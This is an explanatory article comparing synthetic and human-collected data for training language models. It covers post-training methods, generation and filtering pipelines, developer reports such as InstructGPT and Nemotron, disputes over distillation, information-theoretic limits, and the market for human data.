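# Synthetic data versus human-collected data for training language models

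## What training data is and who can produce it

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train it by showing it examples, called training data, and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that its probabilities fit the examples better. People used to write nearly all of these examples, on web pages for other readers or as paid work for the developer. Models now generate a large share. A developer who needs new examples can pay people to write them, gather them from users, or sample them from a model.

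Large developers do all of these at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and mentions crowd workers who choose between answers. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) adds chats from users who allowed their use, and puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The summary gives no proportions, which is typical of commercial developers. Most of what outsiders know about the mixture comes from open models.

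### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and uses by far the most text. The model reads documents and learns to predict each next token. The chip company NVIDIA pretrained its open model Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a first phase of 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety and a second of 5 trillion chosen for quality. Some of this text is synthetic. The largest component, about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second, combines filtered web pages with synthetic web text. Some developers then add a shorter stage called midtraining, which uses more carefully selected material. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, lists midtraining as a separate stage.

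This process produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B output George W. Bush's name, followed by a jumble about Florida's governor, online gambling and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which is the same base model with further training, output Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

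Post-training is the name for that further training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers to example prompts. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training makes this quantity as small as it can:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token, given the prompt and the part of the answer before it. The sum shrinks as the model gives each token of the answer more probability. The formula does not measure whether the answer is good, so the model learns to copy everything in it, including errors.

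Preference training needs a different kind of example: a prompt, two answers to it, and a mark saying which is better. In the classic version the developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score $r$. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained theirs by minimising, over all pairs,

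$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. A later method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model from the pairs directly, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains.

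Reinforcement learning requires prompts and a way to score answers. The model writes the answers during training, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model scores them in reinforcement learning from human feedback, while a program does so in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for example by running tests on the model's code. For verifiable rewards, developers therefore need to find tasks with checkable results.

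### InstructGPT and its annotators

Ouyang and colleagues' paper is the usual starting point for the history because it combined these steps for general instructions and gives figures for what went into each. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers chose them with a screening test of how well they flagged sensitive text, how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers' rankings, and how well they answered sensitive prompts.

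At the outset there was a shortage of prompts. Users of the plain GPT-3 model rarely typed instructions, so the annotators had to invent the first ones. OpenAI trained an early model on their answers, put it on a public test interface, and collected what users typed there, after telling them that it might train on their prompts. The order of events shows in the counts. Of the 12,725 prompts with written answers, called demonstrations, 11,295 came from annotators and 1,430 from customers. Of the 33,207 prompts in the ranking set, customers supplied 26,584. (The figure of 11,295 overstates the number of separate ideas, since the researchers built several examples out of one instruction by swapping in different worked cases.)

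For each prompt in the ranking set, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers. Four answers yield six pairs to compare and nine yield 36, so there were roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. Annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so such labels are noisy even when the team is screened and supervised.

Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with this modest amount of data, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A separate group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The table compares InstructGPT with Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 that Lambert summarises.

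| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | Tülu 3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 prompts with annotators' answers | About 1 million examples, mostly synthetic, from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B |
| Preference training | 33,207 prompts with annotators' rankings of 4 to 9 answers | About 1 million pairs, with answers from the model in training |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 customer prompts, scored by a reward model | About 10,000 prompts with checkable results |

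In two years the fine-tuning set grew by a factor of nearly 80, and most of its text no longer came from people.

### The four parts of an example

Synthetic data is training text, labels or tasks that a model produced, while human-collected data is text, labels or tasks that paid annotators or users wrote or judged. Some definitions of synthetic data are wider. California's training-data disclosure statute, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, counts any process that uses seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics, whether or not a language model is involved.

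A single training example has up to four parts, and each can come from a different source, so calling a whole dataset human or synthetic leaves out a lot. For an assistant that answers a phone company's customers, the prompt is a customer's message, such as a complaint that the bill went up, and the answer is the reply. The label is a judgment on the reply, either a score or a mark that it is better than another reply. Checking means deciding whether the example is fit to train on, for instance by looking up the tariff that the reply quotes.

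By this reckoning InstructGPT's ranking data was already mixed. The prompts and the labels came from people, but the model wrote the answers.

Models play a much larger part in NVIDIA's chat data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, where people contributed only the opening prompts and the strategies for later turns. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the opening prompts are seeds (real or hand-written examples from which a model produces more) taken from LMArena and WildChat, two open collections of conversations. The generator, the model that writes the synthetic data, is GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge, a model that scores answers in place of a person, picks the best. GLM-5 then acts as a user simulator and writes the user's side of the later turns. It follows strategies that NVIDIA's staff wrote by hand, such as challenging an assumption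 or asking for clarification.

The way synthetic data is checked also varies. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a corpus for NVIDIA's next models, with 2.83 trillion synthetic tokens in 22 Indian languages, made from English documents. For the twelve main languages, one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, translated each document and scored the translation against the original from 0 to 100. Translations that scored 75 or more stayed in the corpus, and the model rewrote and retested the others. People reviewed only a sample, to improve the instructions and the checks. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model that grades its own translations may favour them. A program can also do the checking. When NVIDIA had models write code for its graphics chips, it compiled each candidate, tested the numerical results and timed the candidates that passed, without relying on a person's or a model's judgment.

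### A model's own output and a stronger model's output

Synthetic data also differs by which model wrote it. When the generator is stronger than the model being trained, the data adds information from outside the weaker model, because it contains answers that model could not have written. Engineers call this distillation, and it doesn't require new text. To train Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, NVIDIA took a trillion tokens from an existing pretraining mixture and used a larger model to score the 128 most likely next tokens at each position. Lightning learned to match the probabilities given by those scores.

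On-policy data is text sampled from the same model that then trains on it. Such text carries no new information by itself. If a model trains on a fair, unselected sample of its own answers, the updates to its weights are zero on average, because each answer already appears in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Sampling noise remains, and over many generations it can reduce the model's variety and accuracy, a process known as model collapse. A model can learn from on-policy data only if a label or a check favours some answers over others. For example, Lambert recounts that DeepSeek sampled more than 100,000 reasoning examples from an earlier version of R1 and filtered them heavily before training the model on them.

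On-policy text can be useful even when a stronger model is available, because a model trained only on a stronger model's answers gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. In use, it has to continue its own text, and one odd word can put it in a situation unlike any training example. Lambert illustrates the scale of the problem with a result from imitation learning. If a student departs from its teacher with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, the total loss over $L$ steps can grow like $\epsilon L^2$, but the growth can fall to $\epsilon L$ if the teacher also corrects the student in the situations the student gets into. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, since the proof assumes simple right-or-wrong actions, but the difference could still be very large for answers thousands of tokens long.

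NVIDIA combined the two kinds in Nemotron 3 Ultra. The model wrote its own answers, and more than ten specialised versions of it, each trained further in one field, scored every token. The answers were therefore on-policy, and the labels came from stronger models.

### Distribution and coverage

The value of training examples depends on how well they match the inputs the model will receive, whoever produces them. A dataset's distribution is how often each kind of example occurs in it. Suppose the phone company trains its assistant on 1,000 conversations: 600 about bills, 300 about changes of plan and 100 about faults. The customers in these conversations are all polite, but after launch, 15% of real customers write in anger.

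Coverage is the share of real situations that the dataset contains, so this dataset covers 85% when tone is taken into account. An example can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training set, in one respect but not in others. An angry message about a bill has a new tone but a familiar topic. If the company adds ten angry conversations, the dataset covers this case, but anger still appears in only about 1% of the training data, compared with 15% of use. This mismatch is a distribution shift, and only a test would show whether the assistant can handle it.

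Either source could have left this gap. Annotators who play customers may stay courteous, and so may a generator whose instructions never mention temper.

The InstructGPT paper gives an example, using data made by people, of why training data should match the requests a model will receive. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public compilations of language tasks, with about a million examples from each. On requests from OpenAI's customers, annotators preferred these models' answers only 27% to 30% of the time over those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on just 12,725 demonstrations. The researchers think this is because public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Some of the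 demonstrations' prompts came from the same stream of customers, which gave that model some advantage in the test. Matching training data to use is meant to provide that advantage, and here it outweighed an eightyfold difference in the number of examples.

### Three positions

Developers and researchers hold three positions on where post-training data should come from. Some would sample it from models by default and use people only for the seed examples, arguing that models now write better answers than most annotators, and far more of them. Others would keep collecting it from people, arguing that the training is meant to serve what people ask for and prefer, which models can only imitate. A third group would divide the work between models and people, by stage or by the parts of an example. Lambert takes roughly this view, with models supplying most of the answers and people supplying the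 hardest cases and the ground truth. The disagreement is over factual questions: how much useful data a given budget buys from each source, whether model-written sets cover what real users do, whether their answers and labels are accurate enough, whether models get worse when trained on the output of earlier ones, and whether lessons from synthetic examples hold in situations those examples never contained.

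## The case for sampling data from models

Developers who favour sampling post-training data from models by default usually cite cost first. Lambert says in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the 2026 book, that a preference label from a leading model costs a hundredth or less of what a person's label costs, and he credits cheap synthetic data with opening the field to teams that could never have afforded annotators. Synthetic data is also quicker to revise. If the phone company finds that its assistant apologises too much, it can change the generator's instructions and regenerate the whole dataset, perhaps the same day. With annotators, it would have to rewrite the guidelines, retrain the team and pay for every answer again.

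Synthetic data also gives a developer control over what the examples contain. NVIDIA used some prompts from real users to train Nemotron-4 340B, and the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) gives control over the mix as the reason for adding synthetic ones. NVIDIA could set how many prompts were for essays and how many were for question answering, as well as their topics and required formats. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, an open corpus with finer controls. For every question, a program draws settings on six scales, including difficulty, language and the kind of user asking. A fifth of the answers are refusals, corrections of the user or hedged replies, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything.

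A generator can supply situations that no user log contains yet. Before launch, the phone company has no log. A year later, the log may still hold only a handful of messages from people who think an abusive former partner is reading their texts, and the company can't wait for more before it teaches the assistant what to do. NVIDIA had a milder version of this problem with requests that a model cannot fulfil, such as those that need internet access. It showed a model a few human-written examples, then had the model write many more such requests and decline each one. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V3.2 to invent command-line tasks of kinds that existing benchmarks rarely include.

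Sampling data from models is useful only if the answers are good, and early models often wrote poor ones. Lambert places the turning point at models of GPT-4's class. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to write training data or to check it, but within a year or two models were writing far better answers than people. Models of GPT-4's class could also judge answers. Lambert says in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture that accompanies the book, that synthetic data has "largely won" in supervised fine-tuning. The book makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems.

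This is a practitioner's judgment, and Lambert cites no trial in which annotators and models answered the same prompts, but the length of modern training examples supports it. By the lecture's figures, Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per example. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of reasoning examples, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per example. At three-quarters of a word per token, an annotator who wrote 5,000 words a day would need about 1.5 million working days to produce that much text.

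### One complaint through the pipeline

A generation pipeline turns a small set of seeds into a large training set in a series of steps. Developers arrange the steps differently, but a typical pipeline would handle an invented complaint to the phone company like this.

The company starts with a seed, a real message from its old inbox with the name removed: "Why has my bill gone up?" Seeds can also be topics or documents. NVIDIA seeded Nemotron-4's prompts with 3,000 topics, some collected by hand and some written by a model, and with about 29,000 keywords from mathematics and Python.

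Next, the generator writes new prompts. The company asks it for reasons why a bill might rise, picks roaming charges from the list, and requests a complaint in which the customer is partly right, since those are hard to answer well. The first attempt is "Why did you charge me for roaming?" NVIDIA noticed that first attempts are usually very short, so its pipeline asks the generator to make each one more detailed. The revised complaint is "Why did you charge me £38 in Norway when your site says roaming there is free?"

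A generator may give every customer the same voice, so the company adds a persona, a short description of the person writing. One persona might be a retired ferry engineer who has already called twice and is losing patience. The message then becomes "Third time asking: why did you charge me £38 in Norway when your site says roaming there is free?" NVIDIA also gave its simulated users personalities, and afterwards cut their polite remarks to make them read more like real users.

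The generator then takes the assistant's role and writes four answers, using the message, the tariff and the customer's usage. The tariff includes 12 GB of data in Norway and charges £10 for each extra GB, and this customer used 15.8 GB. The first answer promises a refund, and the second stops mid-sentence. The third explains the extra 3.8 GB and offers to set up a data alert. The fourth gives the same explanation after a long paragraph of apology.

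Filtering removes answers that break a rule. A program catches the unfinished answer, and a second check catches the refund, which the assistant has no authority to give. Real filters can be much more elaborate. To train Nemotron 3 Ultra on software repair, NVIDIA collected records of models fixing bugs and threw out many in which the model finished the job badly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists reasons including forbidden version-control commands, endless loops of editing and testing, and long stretches of reading code without changing it.

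The company also removes near-duplicates, which would skew the mix and teach the assistant little. The generator has written another message: "Third time asking: why did you charge me £20 in Spain when your site says roaming there is free?" ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with theirs. Each of these messages has 19 words and they share 17, so they score 17/19, or 0.89, and the company keeps only the first. To find copies in different wording, which word overlap misses, developers convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measure the distance to its nearest neighbour. Checking the prompts before the generator answers them avoids generating answers that nobody will use.

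A judge model compares the two remaining answers to the Norwegian complaint. Such models can favour an answer because of its position, so NVIDIA asked its judge twice, with the order swapped, and kept a pair only when both verdicts agreed. Here the judge prefers the short explanation both times. That gives the company a fine-tuning example (the complaint and the winning answer) and a preference pair (the complaint and both answers). Some developers also write principles for the judge to apply, as Anthropic did in its Constitutional AI method.

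The choice of judge matters. NVIDIA later replaced its general-purpose judge with a reward model. On a public test of hard-to-distinguish answers, where guessing would score 50%, the reward model picked the better answer 87% of the time and the general-purpose judge 54%.

### Self-Instruct, Persona Hub and Magpie

Several of these steps go back to *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), which had GPT-3 write its own training data. The researchers and their labmates started the pool with 175 tasks they wrote by hand. In each round, a program showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and GPT-3 continued the list. The program added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing one was below 0.7.

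GPT-3 then generated an input and an output for each instruction. For classification tasks, it generated the label first and then an input to match, because inputs generated first were skewed toward one label. When the task was to spot grammatical errors, for example, those inputs were usually correct sentences. The procedure yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples.

Many of the generated examples contained errors. One author checked 200 and found that 92% of the instructions made sense, but only 58% of the outputs were right and 54% of the examples were correct in every part. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the examples still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

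Wang and colleagues think the faulty examples helped because most had the right format or were partly correct. Before the training, GPT-3 usually rambled and failed to stop at the right point. So synthetic data was already useful below Lambert's threshold, at least for teaching a model the form of an answer. The stronger models added content that developers could trust.

Self-Instruct drew its variety from 175 seed tasks, while *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024) used Persona Hub, a collection of a billion short descriptions of imagined people. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), which used some of these personas, explains that a model read web texts and identified who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. According to The Decoder's *Tencent researchers unleash an army of AI generated personas for data generation*,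 the team then derived more personas from the relationships of the first ones, so a nurse might lead to a patient's father.

A model given the same request with a different persona each time writes something different each time. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation*, an online summary of the work, reports that a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on 1.07 million maths problems made this way, scored 64.9% on the MATH benchmark, matching a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo. This is good evidence of useful variety but little evidence of realism, since a maths problem can be instructive even if its supposed author resembles no real person.

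*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generated data without seeds. The input to a chat model normally consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and a marker that closes the turn. The researchers gave Llama 3 only the opening marker. Because the model continues whatever text it receives, it wrote a plausible user message, which they fed back to it for an answer.

Xu and colleagues used two versions of Llama 3 to generate Magpie, a set of 4 million instructions with answers. The smaller version produced 3 million of them in 206 GPU-hours, and writing the instructions took about 3% of that time. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on Magpie data. The fine-tuned model beat Meta's chat version on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a model judges the answers, although Meta had used more than 10 million examples.

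Magpie needs no annotators, but it still depends on the work of earlier ones. The researchers suspect that the model has retained the mix of instructions from its original training. If so, whatever data Meta collected from people for that training also shaped the Magpie set.

### What developers report

NVIDIA reports that models generated more than 98% of the data for Nemotron-4 340B's supervised fine-tuning and preference training. People annotated only about 20,000 examples. Half of those were for supervised fine-tuning, and the other half, a set called HelpSteer2, recorded people's judgments of answers.

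The percentage understates how much people contributed. A reward model trained on HelpSteer2 filtered the synthetic conversations and ranked most of the synthetic pairs, so 10,000 human judgments influenced hundreds of thousands of examples. Some of the prompts also came from open collections of real users' chats.

The Nemotron-4 report also shows that a model can surpass the one whose output it was trained on. NVIDIA first generated data with Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. An early Nemotron model trained on that data surpassed Mixtral because it had a better base model, and NVIDIA used it to generate data for the next round.

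Later reports tend to itemise their data without giving a single overall percentage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the post-training recipe from *Olmo 3*, reproduces the *Olmo 3* list of 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. About 302,000, or 14%, come from WildChat, where users typed the prompts. Only 7,132 come from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote.

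*Nemotron 3 Ultra* names the generators for each kind of data. The table gives some of its fine-tuning sets.

| Kind of data | What models did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted the fixes | Real problem reports from GitHub |
| Web research | MiniMax 2.5 and GLM 5.1 carried out the searches | Very hard questions, needing 50 to 100 searches, prepared with data vendors |
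| Command-line work, about 370,000 conversations | DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote some of the tasks and carried them out | Some seed tasks, through public datasets |
| Safety, about 135,000 examples | Models wrote the answers and translated them into six languages | Response policies and spot checks of the translations |
| Conversations that use tools | Models played the user and the surroundings | No examples, since the pipeline is fully synthetic |

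In much of this work, people still define the problems, set the policies, and inspect samples of the results, but they write few of the answers.

Other large developers also rely on model output, but it is harder to establish how heavily. Lambert counts Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models that use newer forms of distillation. *It's All Training* lists recent releases from MiniMax and from Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, among those trained on real documents reworded by a model. Neither source gives the share of training data that is synthetic.

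SYNTH goes furthest in relying on synthetic data. A team led by the company PleIAs expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens and trained small models on nothing else, with no separate post-training. For comparison, the team trained two models of the same design, with 600 million weights, one on ordinary Wikipedia text and one on educational PDFs, then fine-tuned both on about 140,000 conversations and test questions. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than these models on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

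Part of that lead may come from a stronger teacher, because a frontier model wrote the examples that trained SYNTH's generators. SYNTH models also did worse than a similar-sized Qwen model on tests of broad web knowledge, which the researchers attribute to the limited seeds. SYNTH also still depends on human writing, since its facts come from Wikipedia articles.

### Training on another company's outputs

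One objection is legal, since the best generator often belongs to a competitor and a developer may have no right to train on its output. Anthropic's terms of service forbid the practice, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, though it called distillation itself a legitimate method (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation that breaks their terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In July China made a similar accusation against US firms, according to the headline of an AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).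 In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six Chinese firms. That same month the US Justice Department had told a court that training on copyrighted text is fair use, and Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington cannot hold both positions. The two positions rest on different grounds, since fair use is a defence in copyright law and the agencies' complaint is about broken terms of use and evasion of access controls.

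The objection restricts which generator a developer may use, and that can slow its progress. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. NVIDIA has mostly worked around the problem. It chose Mixtral partly for its permissive licence, and it used its own teacher models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. It also removed records that weren't cleared for commercial use from a public web-research dataset, which left about 21,700 of more than 97,000. Open models can carry conditions as well. *EngGPT2* (2026) notes that one NVIDIA dataset was made with Qwen and DeepSeek models, so any model that is trained on it and then distributed must meet both companies' licence requirements.

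## The case for collecting data from people

Developers who still collect data from people argue first that post-training is meant to make a model useful to people. A generator can predict what a customer wants, but only the customer knows whether the reply helped. Suppose the phone company's generator opens every explanation with a warm apology, and the judge gives those replies high scores. If customers dislike the apologies, the company won't find out until they complain.

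People also know things that are missing from a generator's training data. Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that professional work depends on knowing how a task gets done and how a particular company does it, and that models lack both kinds of knowledge. An experienced agent at the phone company knows where to look first when a bill jumps. The agent also knows that staff usually waive a loyal customer's first roaming charge, which a model could not have learned in pretraining if nobody wrote it down.

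Foody runs Mercor, which sells experts' work to AI developers, so he has an interest in the claim. In *A benchmark map of the US economy*, Mercor also tried to measure how much work current tests miss by comparing 29 benchmarks with a list of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations had a task with at least five benchmark prompts, so these benchmarks contain little evidence about whether models can do the work of the other 715. Oxford Languages' *Human-curated vs AI-generated language data*, also from a seller, makes a similar case for slang, regional usage and languages such as Yoruba and Welsh, for which models had less text to learn from.

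Human judgments are also the standard for testing judge models. The phone company can have its staff compare 500 pairs of replies and count how often its judge agrees with them. If another model supplied the reference verdicts, the test would measure only whether two models agree. Lambert is confident in synthetic answers, but he still says that benchmarks and ground-truth labels need a human basis. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that people's labels are noisy but have little bias, while models' labels are consistent but biased.

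### The information argument

Another argument for human data is mathematical. Text sampled from a model can't contain knowledge of the world that was in neither the model nor its prompt. The exact version of this argument is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT-as-scientist* (2023) compares feeding a model's output directly back into the same model to building a perpetual motion machine.

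Let $X$ be the facts that training is meant to teach. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, on average. A generator with weights $Z$ receives a prompt $P$ and outputs a text $T$. Sampling also uses random numbers, but these have nothing to do with $X$. Given the weights and the prompt, then, the text has no further connection with the facts:

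$$X \to (Z,P) \to T$$

The information that all three variables together hold about $X$ can be added up in two ways:

$$I(X;Z,P) + I(X;T \mid Z,P) = I(X;T) + I(X;Z,P \mid T)$$

The second term on the left is zero, because the text adds nothing about $X$ for someone who already has the weights and the prompt. The last term on the right can't be negative. It follows that

$$I(X;T) \le I(X;Z,P)$$

Suppose a phone company allows either 14 or 30 days to dispute a charge, and the two are equally likely without further evidence. Learning the right answer then provides one bit of information. If the model generating the synthetic data has learned a rumour that is right 80% of the time, the rumour provides about 0.28 bits. A million generated conversations that repeat it still provide at most 0.28 bits in total, while one reliable sentence from the billing manager provides the remaining 0.72.

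*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies the data processing inequality to a loop in which each model trains only on the previous model's output. If $Z_t$ is the model after round $t$, then $I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$. At best the loop loses no information about $X$, and in practice it tends towards model collapse.

Statisticians have a parallel result for Fisher information, which measures how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from data. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves that a synthetic sample contains no more Fisher information than the original data. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares generation to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution. Synthetic samples can still improve an estimate by smoothing out noise, though this introduces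 some bias.

The inequality allows distillation, in which a student model learns from a generator that contains more information. The prompt can also supply information, so a generator that rewords a Wikipedia article can pass on facts missing from its weights. The limit matters most to frontier developers, who have no stronger model to learn from.

### How outside information gets in

Li and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that successful pipelines are rarely closed. Developers add a signal $S$ from outside the model, and the limit becomes

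$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S \mid Z_t)$$

The last term is the information about $X$ that the signal contains and the model doesn't. The signal can come from software tests, a proof checker or a tool. For example, the phone company could have the generator calculate the Norwegian roaming charge ten times. Random sampling would make the answers vary, so some attempts would give £38 and others would round the extra data up and give £40. The company's billing program would then supply the information about which answer is right and should be kept.

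A written principle as short as "Never promise a refund" can likewise determine which of a million generated answers stay in the dataset. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset of synthetic data outperformed the full human-written dataset.

Training on data that a model generated and selected itself can help if new inputs add information. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) reports that Llama 2 generated data and selected the best of it, and that a model trained on the selection outperformed the original. The paper attributes the gain to information in the inputs.

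However, the signal has to stay independent of the model being trained. Li and colleagues describe a judge that inferred its own grading criteria and then trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer of the same answers each round, until it rejected nearly all of them. An independent checker can also be wrong. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that filtering brings early gains, but that over many rounds the model converges on the checker's knowledge and biases.

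*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reply, that the data-processing inequality does not account for the amount of computation required. Someone with unlimited computing power who knew the rules of chess would learn nothing from watching a game, since every good move follows from the rules. But AlphaZero, a program that began with the rules and no human games, had to play a huge number of games against itself to become superhuman. For a learner with limited computing power, working out the consequences of what it already has produces something new to learn.

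The researchers define the epiplexity of data as the amount of structure that such a learner can extract from it. To show how much epiplexity depends on the kind of computation that produces the data, they trained language models to predict the output of three cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of 64 cells, either on or off, that a fixed rule updates 48 times. The three programs were equally short and used the same amount of computation. One rule produced a simple pattern, which the models learned almost at once. Another produced output that looked random, and the models made no progress. Only the third rule gave the models much to learn. It produced complex structure, and the models kept improving as they trained for longer.

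Something similar can happen when a language model solves a problem through thousands of tokens of reasoning. The solution was implicit in what the model knew, but it is much easier to learn from a written copy. However, epiplexity measures only the amount of structure, some of which may be useless for the task.

The inequality is therefore a sound objection to closed loops, but a weak argument for human-written text in general, because a compiler can supply outside information too. The argument for human text is strongest where the missing knowledge can't be computed. Nobody can derive the phone company's dispute period from first principles, and no program can check whether a reply will calm an angry customer. Li and colleagues similarly expect the fastest progress in mathematics and code, where programs can verify answers, and more difficulty with open-ended writing and fine safety judgments.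 People also wrote many of the outside signals, including the software tests, the policies and the principles.

### What developers buy in 2026

Much of the data developers now buy from people consists of tasks and ways of grading them. An expert writes a realistic problem and a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers to that problem. For example, a billing specialist might invent a customer who changed plan mid-month and also disputes a roaming charge. The rubric could give three points for spotting that the change caused two line-rental fees and two for the correct roaming charge, but a reply that promises a refund would score zero. A judge model can then apply the rubric to thousands of attempts by the model in training, so the specialist doesn't have to read them.

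Li and colleagues' theory gives a reason to prefer a rubric to an example answer. Suppose 1,024 replies would be equally good. Training on one of them teaches the model which one the specialist happened to write. That is $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of information that don't matter to customers. Training with a rubric that all 1,024 replies satisfy teaches the model only what makes a reply acceptable.

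Developers also still buy preference judgments. According to Lambert, models' preference labels perform about as well as people's in academic experiments, yet frontier laboratories treat human preference data as an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. This may mean the laboratories have better evidence than academics do. Lambert suggests that some of the value may instead come from the prompts or users' implicit feedback, and says no study has determined the right balance of human and synthetic data across all domains.

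A newer product is the agent environment, a working copy of workplace software where a model can practise. The phone company's version might be a replica of its billing system with invented accounts. The model would try to correct a bill, and a program would check whether the account was now correct. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Mercor also builds private benchmarks for companies, on the grounds that a model that scores well on public benchmarks may still fail on a firm's own policies and edge cases.

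### Revenue and the growth in demand

Laboratories rarely disclose what they spend on human data, but their suppliers' revenues give some idea. Mercor, one such supplier, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop foundation models, so they spent roughly $560 million with Mercor in six months. According to Riley, Mercor's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year by June.

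Surge AI had revenue of $1.4 billion in 2025, according to *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026). Its competitor Scale AI told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just short of $1 billion, up from $870 million. Scale's total includes AI applications for businesses and governments, so it overstates what the company earned from data.

These sales grew as synthetic data spread, and the two trends are compatible. When models wrote poor answers, developers needed people to write every good one. Developers can now generate thousands of attempts at a single task, so good tasks and reliable grading have become the scarce resources. The work has also become more specialised. An ordinary reader can tell whether a chatbot is polite, but judging a legal argument or a diagnosis may take a lawyer or a doctor, whose time costs more.

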